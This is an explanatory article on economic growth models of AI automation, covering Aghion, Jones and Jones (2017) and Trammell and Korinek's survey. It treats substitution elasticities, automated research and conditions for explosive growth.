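# Growth models of AI automation: Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) and the Trammell–Korinek survey

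## Growth theory and models of automation before 2017

Growth models of AI automation are simplified mathematical descriptions of an economy in which machines take over work that people used to do. Economists use them to study how artificial intelligence would affect output growth and the division of income between workers and the owners of machines. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Depending on a model's assumptions, AI keeps growth at roughly that rate, raises it to a higher constant rate, or makes it keep accelerating, in some versions so fast that output becomes infinite at a finite date.

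Two works frame most of the discussion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least two centuries old, and worked out what happens when automation reaches first production and then research. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) surveyed economists' existing models and the range of outcomes they allow. The Annual Review of Economics published a version of the survey in 2026. Both works build on standard growth theory and on economist Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation.

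### Output, capital and steady growth

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual inputs are labor (L), the work people do, and capital (K), the stock of machines, buildings and software that people have made for use in production. The most common version is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A K^α L^(1 − α)

Here Y is total output, A is the level of technology, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If capital and labor both double, output doubles. If capital alone doubles and α is one third, output rises by only about 26%, because the same number of people have to work more machines.

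The exponent α also determines how income is divided between capital and labor. In a competitive market, firms pay each input what one more unit of it adds to output. Under Cobb-Douglas, this gives the owners of capital a fraction α of national income, called the capital share, and leaves workers with 1 − α, the labor share. Trammell and Korinek say the capital share in developed countries has historically been about one third.

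Capital comes from output that people save instead of consuming. Suppose a country saves a fifth of its output each year, while a twentieth of its capital wears out. As long as the capital stock is worth less than four years of output, saving adds more capital than wears out, and the stock grows. But each addition to the stock raises output by less than the one before. Once capital reaches four years of output, saving only replaces what wears out, and with technology and the workforce fixed, growth stops. Lasting growth in income per person therefore has to come from growth in A.

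The data fit this picture fairly well. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, Jones (2015) breaks down the 2.5% average annual growth in output per hour in American private business between 1948 and 2013. A rising ratio of capital to output contributed 0.1 percentage points, and a more educated workforce and other changes in its composition contributed 0.3. The remaining 2.0 points are total factor productivity (TFP), the growth that changes in the amounts of capital and labor do not explain. The TFP figure is so large partly because it includes growth from the extra capital accumulated in response to better technology.

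In the 1950s and 1960s the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed regularities that a theory of growth ought to reproduce. The list, which Jones and Romer (2010) reprint, includes a stable ratio of capital to output and a stable return on capital. The two regularities that matter most for automation are that output per worker grows at a sustained rate and that capital and labor take stable shares of national income. An economy with both is on a balanced growth path.

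The American record fits the first regularity closely. In Jones's figures, income per person grew at 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007, through electrification, the Depression, a world war and the arrival of the computer. Growth was much less steady over a longer span. Living standards in Western Europe and its American offshoot roughly doubled between the year 1 and 1820, then rose more than twentyfold in the next two centuries. Because the growth rate has changed substantially at least once, a model's fit to the period since 1870 is weak evidence that the same rate will continue.

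### Substitution, weak links and cost disease

A machine may be very good at some tasks and useless at others. The economy's gain from it depends on how well the first kind of task can substitute for the second. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because people don't buy extra left shoes when the price of left shoes falls. Perfect substitutes have an infinite σ, and buyers use only the cheaper one. The Cobb-Douglas production function has σ = 1.

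Take an economy with two equally weighted halves of the tasks, producing X₁ and X₂. With a constant elasticity of substitution, total output is

Y = (½ X₁^ρ + ½ X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, ρ equals −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(½/X₁ + ½/X₂). With each half at an output of 1, the total is 1. Now let machines make the output of the first half infinite. The term ½/X₁ vanishes, and Y is 1 divided by ½, which is 2. Infinite success in half of all tasks has doubled the total and no more. Other values of σ give very different results from the same improvement:

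| Output of the first half (second half stays at 1) | Total, σ = 0.5 | Total, σ = 1 | Total, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Infinite | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Share of spending on the first half when its output is 100 | 1% | 50% | 91% |

Inputs are gross complements when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1, so the scarce input limits output. When σ is above 1, they are gross substitutes, and output can keep growing through the plentiful input alone. Under gross complements, a task that is essential and hard to improve is a weak link, or bottleneck. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the computer as an example. A desktop now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone must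 still decide which matrix to invert.

Most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5. This elasticity is not quite the same as the elasticity between tasks, because firms can respond to cheap capital by using it for tasks that people used to do.

The last row of the table shows what economists call cost disease, an effect the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Sectors whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of spending, while sectors with slower productivity growth, such as live entertainment, take up more of it. This happens because the relative prices of the fast-growing sectors' goods fall proportionally more than their relative output rises. With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold rise in the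 first half's relative output cuts its relative price by a factor of 10,000, so its share of spending drops from 50% to about 1%.

Total growth slows as a result, because a sector's contribution to it is the sector's own growth rate times its share of spending. If the first half grows by 10% a year and the second does not grow, total output grows by 5% a year at first. Once the first half has expanded a hundredfold, its 10% growth adds only 0.1% a year to total output.

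### Where technology comes from

In the formulas so far, A rises for no stated reason. Paul Romer's 1990 work made it the product of research, relying on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, contrasts computers with the code for a spreadsheet. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the code only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which in turn depends on how many people are looking for them.

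The idea production function puts this into symbols. With R for the number of researchers and θ for a constant, the amount of new technology in a year is

Ȧ = θ R^λ A^φ

The exponent λ gives the returns to more research effort at one time. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, so that doubling their number yields less than double the ideas. The exponent φ describes how ideas already found affect the search for new ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

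Ȧ/A = θ R^λ A^(φ − 1)

Romer's model corresponds to φ = 1. A then drops out of the right-hand side, so a fixed number of researchers produces steady growth forever, and more researchers produce faster growth. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected to the second implication because industrial countries had greatly expanded their research effort without their growth rates rising.

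Jones modified the model by assuming that φ is less than 1. As A rises, A^(φ − 1) then shrinks, so a constant number of researchers produces ever slower growth. The growth rate stays steady only if the number of researchers rises just fast enough to offset this decline. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the two effects balance when technology grows at λn/(1 − φ), or n/(1 − φ) when λ = 1.

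If the number of researchers grows at 3% a year, technology grows at 6% a year when φ is 0.5, 3% when φ is zero, and 1% when φ is −2. When φ is between zero and 1, past discoveries make researchers more productive, but less than proportionally. When φ is zero, they have no effect. When φ is negative, each researcher adds less to technology in absolute terms as knowledge accumulates, perhaps because earlier generations made the easy discoveries. Jones's 2021 paper puts φ at around −2 for the American economy.

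Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Growth comes from research within the model, but its long-run rate depends on n. Because researchers cannot outnumber the population, n cannot exceed population growth indefinitely. Shifting more people into research raises growth only temporarily. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US growth since 1950, and that the rest came from more schooling, a better allocation of resources and a rising share of people in research. None of these improvements can continue forever, so the model implies that growth will eventually slow unless something other than people can do research.

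### Zeira's model and the puzzle it left

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied how inventions that let producers make a product with less labor but more capital affect inequality between nations. Producers adopt these inventions only in countries where productivity is already high, because where wages are low, workers remain cheaper than machines. Adoption widens the gap between the high-productivity countries and the rest.

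The version that later work on AI uses is a simplification by Aghion and colleagues. Output comes from a list of tasks, combined in Cobb-Douglas form:

Y = A X₁^α₁ X₂^α₂ … Xₙ^αₙ, with exponents that add up to 1

People do each task until it is automated, after which a unit of capital does what a unit of labor did. If firms allocate capital and labor efficiently across their respective tasks, the production function simplifies, apart from a constant, to Y = A K^α L^(1 − α). The exponent α is the combined weight of the automated tasks. If all tasks have equal weight, α equals the automated share of tasks, β. In an economy with three equally weighted tasks, α is one third when one task is automated and two thirds when two are.

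Automation also raises growth, through saving. If technology improves by g percent, output immediately rises by g percent. A constant fraction of output is invested in new capital, so the capital stock eventually rises by g percent too, adding a further αg percent to output. Part of that increase is also invested, and the process repeats, with each increase α times the size of the last. The increases add up to g/(1 − α), the long-run growth rate of income per person.

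Suppose technology improves at a rate g of 1.33% a year. With α at one third, successive rounds of growth add 1.33, 0.44, 0.15 percentage points and so on, and income per person grows at 2%. With α at two thirds, the rounds shrink more slowly, from 1.33 to 0.89 to 0.59, and growth settles at 4%. Growth and the capital share both double, although technology improves no faster, because more of the economy now runs on capital, which can be built up through saving.

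Both predictions conflict with Kaldor's regularities. Machines have been taking over tasks since the spinning jenny, so by this logic growth and the capital share should have been rising for two centuries, but neither rose for most of the twentieth century. The labor share has fallen in recent decades, but by far less than so much automation would imply.

One possible reply, from Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), is that it took all the extraordinary inventions since 1870 just to keep growth at 2%. This fits well with a φ below 1 and could explain the steady growth rate, but in Zeira's model it doesn't explain the income shares. If α had risen from one third to two thirds while g fell from 1.33% to 0.67%, growth would have stayed at 2%, but capital's share of national income would have risen to two thirds.

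Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed a different answer in 2016. In their model, research can automate an old task or invent a new one that at first only people can do. If both kinds of research advance at the same pace, the automated share of tasks stays constant, and so do the capital share and the growth rate. The 2023 version of Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, gives a reason why the two might keep pace. When automation runs ahead, the economy has too little capital to perform all the tasks that machines could do, so another automation technique is worth little at that point. When new tasks run ahead, capital is concentrated in a narrow range of old tasks, so automating another is profitable. These incentives do not guarantee balance, and for some rates of saving and automation the labor share falls to zero.

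The account fits the near-complete turnover of occupations since the Industrial Revolution, but it is hard to reconcile with tasks being gross complements. Jones and Tonetti point out that when every task is essential, adding a task can lower output, because it creates another potential weak link. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model avoids this problem by having each new task replace an old one. Jones and Tonetti prefer to think of tasks as permanent and the procedures for doing them as new. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Aghion and colleagues (2017) also kept the list of tasks fixed, and lowered the elasticity of substitution between tasks below Zeira's value of 1.

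## 2017: Aghion, Jones and Jones on automated production, automated research and singularities

When σ is below 1, the tasks that people still do limit total output. In Aghion and colleagues' model, which makes this assumption, automation can continue for centuries and reach almost every task while workers keep most of national income. The assumption also makes explosive growth much harder to reach.

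### Automated production

In the model, capital performs a fraction β of all tasks and labor performs the rest. Each input spreads evenly over its own tasks, so every automated task gets K/β units of capital and every remaining task gets L/(1 − β) units of labor. Total output is

Y = A [β (K/β)^ρ + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = A / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

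The capital share is the part of the denominator that comes from β²/K. With A and L both at 1, an economy with 10 units of capital changes as follows when automation advances and then when capital doubles:

| Automated share (β) | Capital (K) | Output | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.6 | 9% | 3.3 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 8.4 | 47% | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 11.0 | 31% | 7.6 |

Automation here augments labor and dilutes capital, though one might expect it to work like an improvement in machines. When β rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the 10 units of capital are spread over more tasks, so capital per automated task falls from 20 to 13.3. The one unit of labor is concentrated on half as many tasks, so labor per task doubles from 2 to 4. In the formula, K is in effect multiplied by B = 1/β², which falls from 4 to 1.8, and L by C = 1/(1 − β)², which rises from 4 to 16. Output changes as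 if every worker had become four times as productive and every machine less than half as productive. With σ above 1, automation would instead augment capital and dilute labor.

Output rises on balance because labor was the scarce input. Automating another task raises output only while each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets labor. With 10 units of capital and one of labor, that is true until 91% of tasks are automated.

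Automation raises the capital share by giving capital more tasks, but capital accumulation lowers it through cost disease, by making the products of capital cheaper. Aghion and colleagues don't predict which effect will be larger, because that depends on how quickly firms find ways to automate, and economists know too little about that.

On one path to balanced growth, firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks every year. About half of all tasks are automated after 70 years and 90% after 230, but a few always remain. With σ at 0.5, the multiplier on labor, C, grows at 2% a year because a fixed workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. Saving lets the capital stock grow at the same rate, and output also grows at 2%.

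The capital share stays well below 100% even as β approaches 1. The economy in the earlier example saves a fifth of its output and loses a twentieth of its capital each year. At 2% growth, its capital settles at 0.20/(0.02 + 0.05), or about 2.9 years of output. In the long run, the capital share equals this ratio raised to the power ρ, so the share is 35% here. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, which starts with no automation and a capital share of zero, the share levels off near one third.

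This result has two limits. If automation runs too fast, saving can't supply enough machines, so capital becomes the scarce input and its share of income approaches 100%. In the example, that happens when firms automate more than about 7.5% of the remaining tasks each year.

The result also assumes that A is constant, so technology improves only by automating more tasks, not by making better machines for tasks already automated. If machines improve too, growth stays balanced only when the improvement exactly offsets the dilution of capital. In another simulation, A grows at 2% a year and automation advances at the pace that keeps the capital share constant for 150 years. Growth accelerates because output grows at the rate of A plus β times the growth rate of capital, so each percent of capital growth adds more to output as β rises.

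The Unjournal, which publishes signed evaluations of research, commissioned two reviews of the paper. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, gave it 92 out of 100 and thought its task-based production model belonged in all but the most elementary introductions to growth theory. In standard theory, steady growth requires technology that makes workers more productive and leaves capital unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with history, because machines have improved enormously while human bodies have not. The task-based model resolves the puzzle because, in it, new machines make workers more productive by taking over some of their tasks.

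Benzell (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, gave the paper 80 and also praised the model, but the two reviewers interpret the data on income shares differently. Trammell thinks the capital share and the ratio of capital to output have both risen over the long run. In a standard production function, that would imply σ is above 1. The task model can produce both increases with σ below 1 because β also rises. Benzell thinks the increase is mostly in profits, which statistics often count as capital income, and that the share going to physical capital may have fallen.

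The paper's industry data are inconclusive on this. Carmakers bought more than 56% of the industrial robots installed in the United States in 2014, yet across industries, robot adoption had little correlation with changes in the capital share from 2004 to 2014. One would expect this if automation and cost disease roughly cancel out, but robots were still a small part of the capital stock, and market power and the decline of unions were also changing income shares.

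### Automated research

Sequencing genomes and analyzing data used to take far more human labor than they do now. Aghion and colleagues therefore apply the same task structure to the idea production function, with κ as the automated share of research tasks. To isolate the effect, they let goods production use only labor and ideas, Y = AL, and set λ to 1:

Ȧ = A^φ [(BK)^ρ + (CR)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is again the number of researchers. B and C are the multipliers from the production model, with κ in place of β.

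Suppose κ rises once and then stays constant. If σ and φ are both below 1, technology reaches a higher level than it otherwise would, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change, because the remaining human tasks still limit research. If σ equals 1, the long-run growth rate rises, as in Zeira's model. If σ is above 1, growth generally explodes even without any new automation, because capital can produce ideas without researchers. Aghion and colleagues take this as a reason to focus on σ below 1.

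Continuing automation has a lasting effect. If a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks is automated each year, C grows at a steady rate g_C. As long as capital is plentiful, the pace of discovery depends on CR, the number of researchers multiplied by their growing concentration. Technology then grows at

g_A = (g_C + n)/(1 − φ)

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Without automation, this is the semi-endogenous growth rate n/(1 − φ). With φ at 0.5 and researchers growing at 1% a year, technology grows at 2%. If the number of researchers stops growing but automation raises C by 1% a year, technology still grows at 2%. Automation has replaced population growth as the source of growth.

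The substitution works only if the supply of machines for research keeps up. If the number of researchers is constant, φ must be above 0 for this to happen. The machines come out of total output, which in this version grows only as fast as technology and the workforce combined. If φ is −2, Jones's estimate for the United States, technology grows too slowly to supply them, and capital becomes the bottleneck in research. If the number of researchers grows at 1% a year, automation could then raise technology growth from 0.33% to at most 0.5%. If their number stays constant, technology growth would still fall toward zero.

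Trammell also points out that the paper takes the pace of research automation as given, although that pace presumably results from research. If the pace depends on technology instead, growth can explode for some parameter values.

### Explosive growth and its obstacles

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Writers have used "singularity" for both. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge appears to have meant Type II, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, appears to have meant Type I.

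Infinite output is physically impossible, but Trammell doesn't count this as an objection, since endless exponential growth is presumably impossible too. The labels describe how growth behaves under given conditions, and a real economy could follow either path for a while.

Full automation of goods production gives a Type I explosion if technology keeps improving. Full automation of research can do more. Capital then replaces researchers altogether, and the idea production function becomes Ȧ = K A^φ. Because better technology raises output and therefore capital, a simplified version puts A in place of K:

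Ȧ = A^(1 + φ)

The growth rate of technology is then A^φ, which rises with A whenever φ is above 0. If φ is 0.5 and technology starts growing at 2% a year, it takes 29 years to double, then 21, then 15, and each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into 100 years, at which point A is infinite. When φ is 0, every doubling takes the same time, and when φ is negative, each takes longer than the last.

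The explosion still occurs when capital is added back to the model. In suitable units and ignoring depreciation, the product of the growth rates of technology (A) and capital (K) is A^φ. Technology eventually grows faster than capital, so its growth rate must exceed A^(φ/2), which is enough for a Type II explosion.

Whether φ would be above 0 for machines depends on why ideas have become harder to find. One explanation is the burden of knowledge, in which human researchers must learn more and more before they reach the frontier of their field. An AI might be less affected by this because it could take in far more of what is already known. The other explanation is "fishing out", in which earlier researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, and this would limit AI as well. An estimate of φ from human research can't separate the two, so it is an uncertain guide to research done by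 machines.

A Type II explosion is also possible with only partial automation. Let goods production be Y = A^η K^α L^(1 − α), where η is the exponent on ideas, and let the idea production function be Ȧ = K^κ R^λ A^φ. Both are Cobb-Douglas, so α and κ are the automated shares of goods production and research. With population and research labor constant, growth explodes if

η/(1 − α) · κ/(1 − φ) > 1

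The left side measures the strength of a feedback loop between technology and capital. A 1% improvement in technology raises output, and saving turns part of the extra output into capital until the capital stock is η/(1 − α)% larger. A 1% increase in capital eventually raises technology by κ/(1 − φ)%. If the product of these two percentages is above 1, each round of the loop produces a larger increase than the last.

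With η at 1, φ at −2 and the same automated share in goods and research, the threshold is 75%. At a share of 80%, a 1% improvement in technology leads to 5% more capital, which improves technology by a further 1.33%. At 60%, the further improvement is only 0.5%, and the effect dies out. Automating research alone would not be enough, because even with κ at 1, α would have to exceed two thirds, about twice the historical capital share. The condition also does not determine when growth would noticeably accelerate, and an economy just past the threshold could grow at ordinary rates for a long time first.

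The published proof of the condition contained an error, which Trammell found and corrected. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, presents a simpler proof, which OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro produced in December 2025. The proof replaces capital and technology with k = K^(1 − α) and a = A^(1 − φ). Ignoring wear on capital, the yearly increase in k is proportional to a^(η/(1 − φ)), and the increase in a is proportional to k^(κ/(1 − α)). The product of the two exponents is the left side of the condition. When it is above 1, the yearly increase in a is eventually at least proportional to a raised to some power greater than 1, as with A in the simplified research equation.

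If α and κ both approach 1, the left side grows without limit whatever the value of φ. Fully automating both goods production and research therefore leads to a Type II explosion, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell thinks this should have been the paper's main result, but Aghion and colleagues never quite state it.

The three-quarters threshold depends heavily on the Cobb-Douglas form. If σ is below 1, as it probably is, a fixed set of tasks that only people can do eventually limits output, however small the set. Partial automation could still raise growth, but an explosion would require automating every task, so three quarters is likely too low. Davidson and Halperin, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the feedback condition to many linked research sectors and find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast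 enough.

Futurists often tell a different story, in which an AI first improves itself and the economy follows. Aghion and colleagues model this by separating cognitive tasks from physical ones. Productivity in cognitive tasks follows the same kind of equation as before:

Ȧ_cognitive = A_cognitive^(1 + ω)

If ω is above 0, machine intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. But improvements to an AI may also get harder to find ("fishing out"), which could keep ω at or below 0.

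Infinite intelligence would not necessarily make output infinite. If physical tasks are essential to production, as Aghion and colleagues think they plainly are, unlimited intelligence has only a modest direct effect on output. It could have a larger effect through research. If a superintelligence could keep finding ways to make physical work more productive, output would explode too.

The laws of physics might prevent this. The fastest computer of 2016 performed more than 100 billion times as many operations per second as Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of 1943. Power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains. If an essential physical task has such a limit, growth eventually depends on that task. Aghion and colleagues note that economic growth has not accelerated despite the gains in computing. This is good evidence that progress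 in one input can leave growth unchanged, but weaker evidence about what would happen if machines took over most of the other tasks too.

The ceiling on output can be very high. With σ at 0.5, infinite productivity in 90% of tasks multiplies total output by 10 if the remaining tasks keep the same inputs. If all the freed labor and capital can move into the remaining 10%, output rises 100-fold. The ceiling rules out a Type II explosion, but output could still grow very fast for many years before reaching it.

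### Ownership, saving and the work left for people

In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, published alongside the paper, Francois (2019) considers a world in which machines do everything better than people, including inventing better machines. Scientists at the 2017 conference persuaded him that this will eventually happen, though perhaps not for generations. His main question is who would own the machines.

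Today, high taxes on successful inventors can discourage invention. Once machines do all the inventing, Francois argues, society could share out the income from the machines without slowing growth. The machines' owners would probably resist, and he expects massive unrest if they succeed. The countries most likely to develop such machines protect private property strongly and tax innovators lightly, so they may be badly placed to share the gains.

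Francois also expects people to have plenty of work left in deciding what the machines should aim for. He imagines a society that programs its machines in 2035 to maximize human welfare, but by 2050 cares about other mammals as much as about people. Someone would have to find out what the machines were doing, explain it to the public and work out what the public now wanted. Machines could help, but they could not settle the question alone, because their goals would be under review. In the task model, this work would be a weak link only if production had to wait for the decisions.

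His claim that redistribution would cost nothing leaves out saving, which is also Benzell's main complaint about the paper. Aghion and colleagues assume that a constant fraction of output is invested, whoever receives the income. In earlier work, Benzell and his coauthors modeled an economy in which young people save from their wages and retired people spend their savings. In that model, automation shifts income from the young to the old, so saving falls, in some cases so far that later generations have lower output and welfare than they would have had without the new technology.

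The same problem could arise under public ownership. Benzell's example is Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, which he reads as depicting a society that has highly capable robots but stays poor because its socialist government reinvests too little. In their 2023 *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, Aghion, Jones and Jones accepted all of the two reviewers' points.

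## 2020 to 2026: Trammell and Korinek's survey of when automation speeds growth

Aghion and colleagues mostly studied economies in which people keep some essential tasks. Trammell and Korinek ask what happens when machines can do virtually all the work in production, research, or both.

Trammell and Korinek's answer became more definite over time. The first version of their survey, a working paper from October 2020, had a subtitle that began "A guide to the vast range of possibilities". In the February 2023 text, they listed outcomes from shrinking output to a Type II explosion. In the October 2023 abstract, they wrote that AI in production "typically speeds up growth and lowers the labor share". By September 2025 they held that fully automating production would "robustly" lower the labor share and raise growth dramatically. In 2023 they expected automating research to speed growth further,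 but in 2025 they thought it might not transform growth on its own. The Annual Review of Economics article followed in 2026.

The new confidence comes partly from a narrower question, since the 2025 abstract covers the full automation of production, while the 2023 abstract covered any AI that increases production.

### Machines that build machines

The simplest case is perfect substitution, in which output is

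Y = BK + CL

B and C are the productivity of capital and labor. Machines no longer need workers, so B is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose B is 0.5, the economy saves 40% of its output, and a tenth of its capital wears out each year. For each existing machine, the economy adds 0.2 machines a year and loses 0.1 to wear, so the capital stock grows by at least 10% a year even without new inventions. The labor share, CL/(BK + CL), falls toward zero as machines accumulate.

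If B rises too, growth accelerates. Doubling B to 1 raises growth in this example from 10% to 30%, and steady improvement in B produces a Type I explosion. Such improvement is likely because the incentives for research change. Making labor more productive is profitable today because labor is the scarce input, but once capital can drive output alone, improving the machines becomes profitable.

Any σ that stays above 1 has the same long-run effect on growth and the labor share as perfect substitution. But machines also have to be productive enough. If the economy in the example saved only 20% of its output, those savings would only replace the machines that wear out.

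Falling saving rates could therefore slow the process, but Trammell and Korinek argue that lower saving normally wouldn't stop it, because the return on saving rises with the productivity of machines. In standard theory, investors plan for their consumption to grow faster when returns are higher. With typical preferences, an investor plans for consumption growth of 3% a year when capital earns 10%, and 23% when it earns 50%. To consume that much more later, people have to keep investing now. Saving would fall far enough to stop the process only if people quickly lost interest in postponing consumption as they became richer.

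This argument is weaker for an economy like Benzell's, where saving comes out of wages. If wages stagnate, each new generation can invest only a limited amount, however high the return.

Growth can also accelerate when machines replace labor only in making other machines. If consumer goods still need workers and σ in producing them is exactly 1, consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital and the labor share stays constant. With α at one third, 30% growth in capital gives 10% growth in consumption. If σ is below 1, labor limits consumption again. Trammell and Korinek set the σ = 1 case aside because it depends on one exact value.

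Rising wages can lead to full automation even if robots never improve or get cheaper. Suppose a robot that can do any job costs $2 million, while other capital earns 10% a year. If a worker costs $50,000 a year, the robot saves its owner only 2.5% of its price annually, so nobody buys one. Once wages reach $200,000, the robot also earns 10%. At 2% wage growth, that takes 70 years. From then on, firms put new capital into robots and labor's share of income starts to fall.

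Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth with a falling labor share will probably occur eventually, regardless of current data. They assume only that machines able to replace human labor can be built at some finite cost and that wages keep rising. Slower wage growth would delay this outcome.

### Natural resources

Machines need land, energy and minerals. If σ between these resources and everything else is 1, resource owners receive a fixed share of income and the long-run growth rate is g/(1 − α), as in Zeira's model. With a capital share of one third, the multiplier 1/(1 − α) is 1.5. If machines also take over labor's share and resources keep 5%, α becomes 0.95 and the multiplier is 20. Technology growth of 1.33% a year would then yield output growth of about 27% instead of 2%. Growth no longer accelerates forever, but Trammell and Korinek call this a technicality when α is so close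 to 1.

The economy could take a long time to approach the long-run growth rate of 27%. If a fifth of output is saved and a twentieth of capital wears out each year, 27% growth requires machines that produce about 1.6 times their own value annually, compared with about 0.35 times in an economy growing at 2%. If automation left that ratio at 0.35 at first, growth would start near 3% and take about 65 years to reach 10%. For growth to rise dramatically within a few years, AI would have to make capital much more productive straight away.

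Less than 5% of income now goes to resources, and that share isn't noticeably rising. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth's surface. But if resources and other inputs are gross complements, the resource share will rise as machines multiply, and resources will eventually limit output unless technology for using them improves.

### Research automated on its own

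Research may reach full automation before production does. In one study of language models that Trammell and Korinek cite, scientists and researchers were the most exposed of 11 job groups. Research also produces information, which an AI can supply without a body.

Suppose machines do all the research but production still needs people. Capital grows in line with output, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually brings 1% more capital for research. That raises the flow of ideas by λ%. Meanwhile, ideas become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate of technology by (1 − φ)%. The result is

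Ȧ/A ∝ A^(λ − (1 − φ)) L^λ

Growth explodes if λ exceeds 1 − φ. Otherwise it still depends on population growth, n, and its long-run rate rises from λn/(1 − φ) to λn/(1 − φ − λ). The effect of automating research alone therefore depends on the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which economists can estimate by comparing how fast technology has improved with how fast research effort has grown.

| Source of the estimate | λ/(1 − φ) | Growth if it held for all research and n = 1% |
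|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | About 1/3 | Rises from 0.33% to 0.5% |
| Whole economy, corrected for researchers' ability | About 3/5 | Rises from 0.6% to 1.5% |
| Software | Above 1 | Type II explosion |
| Semiconductors | About 5 | Type II explosion |

The estimate of 1/3 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). At that value, automating research raises long-run growth only from n/3 to n/2.

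Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that such estimates overstate how much harder ideas have become to find, because the average researcher has also become less able. The share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, mostly because many more people go to college. From earnings data, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Part of their evidence is that people who leave research for other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that the researchers closest to leaving are less able than average.

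If effective research effort grew more slowly than the number of researchers, each unit of effort was more productive than it seemed. Correcting for this raises predicted long-run growth by a factor of 1.85, which turns 1/3 into about 3/5. The correction uses earnings as a proxy for ability, but it may be especially relevant to AI because a laboratory can run many copies of its best model instead of adding less able ones.

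Bloom and colleagues found that the number of researchers needed to double chip density is more than 18 times what it was in the early 1970s. Even so, chip efficiency grew five times as fast as research effort, which gives a ratio of 5. In software, the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown more slowly. Both estimates assume that advances in other fields contributed nothing. If chipmakers benefited from better chemistry and optics, for example, the true ratio is lower.

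Even at 1/3, growth could surge for a while. If AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. A surge in research might also produce machines that automate production, so research might not be the only automated sector for long.

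### What could hold research back

The estimates give only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ. λ and 1 − φ could both be close to zero, in which case extra researchers would add almost nothing at any one time. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and this could put a ceiling on the growth rate of technology. Automation would then bring growth closer to the ceiling but not above it. Machines might raise the ceiling if one large, well-connected system can do what many separate researchers can't. Trammell and Korinek think economists can only speculate about this today.

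Research may also need information from the wider economy. Language models improved rapidly once developers learned to use internet text, and further progress may require records of what people learn on the job. If research needs such information and nothing can replace it, progress depends on output growth as well as computing power. The high estimates for software would then overstate what virtual researchers could achieve on their own.

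Creative destruction puts an economic limit on the pace of innovation. A firm profits from an invention only until a rival produces a better one, so faster innovation gives each inventor less time to earn back the cost. Innovations can't keep arriving faster if firms expect each one to become obsolete almost immediately. In many models of creative destruction, capital is the only input to research, yet growth remains steady.

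Automation can even reduce growth. In an appendix to their 2017 paper, Aghion and colleagues considered innovation in two stages, only one of which AI speeds up. Faster AI research shortens the monopoly that rewards success in the other stage, so firms invest less in human research, and growth is slower on balance. This result depends on firms doing research for profit, so public funding could weaken it.

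### Automating both

As in the 2017 model, the result is a Type II explosion for any φ. Research doesn't have to be fully automated, as long as capital contributes to it. Once production is fully automated, capital grows exponentially without people, and the research effort it supports keeps technology growing. Better technology raises the growth rate of capital, which makes research effort grow faster.

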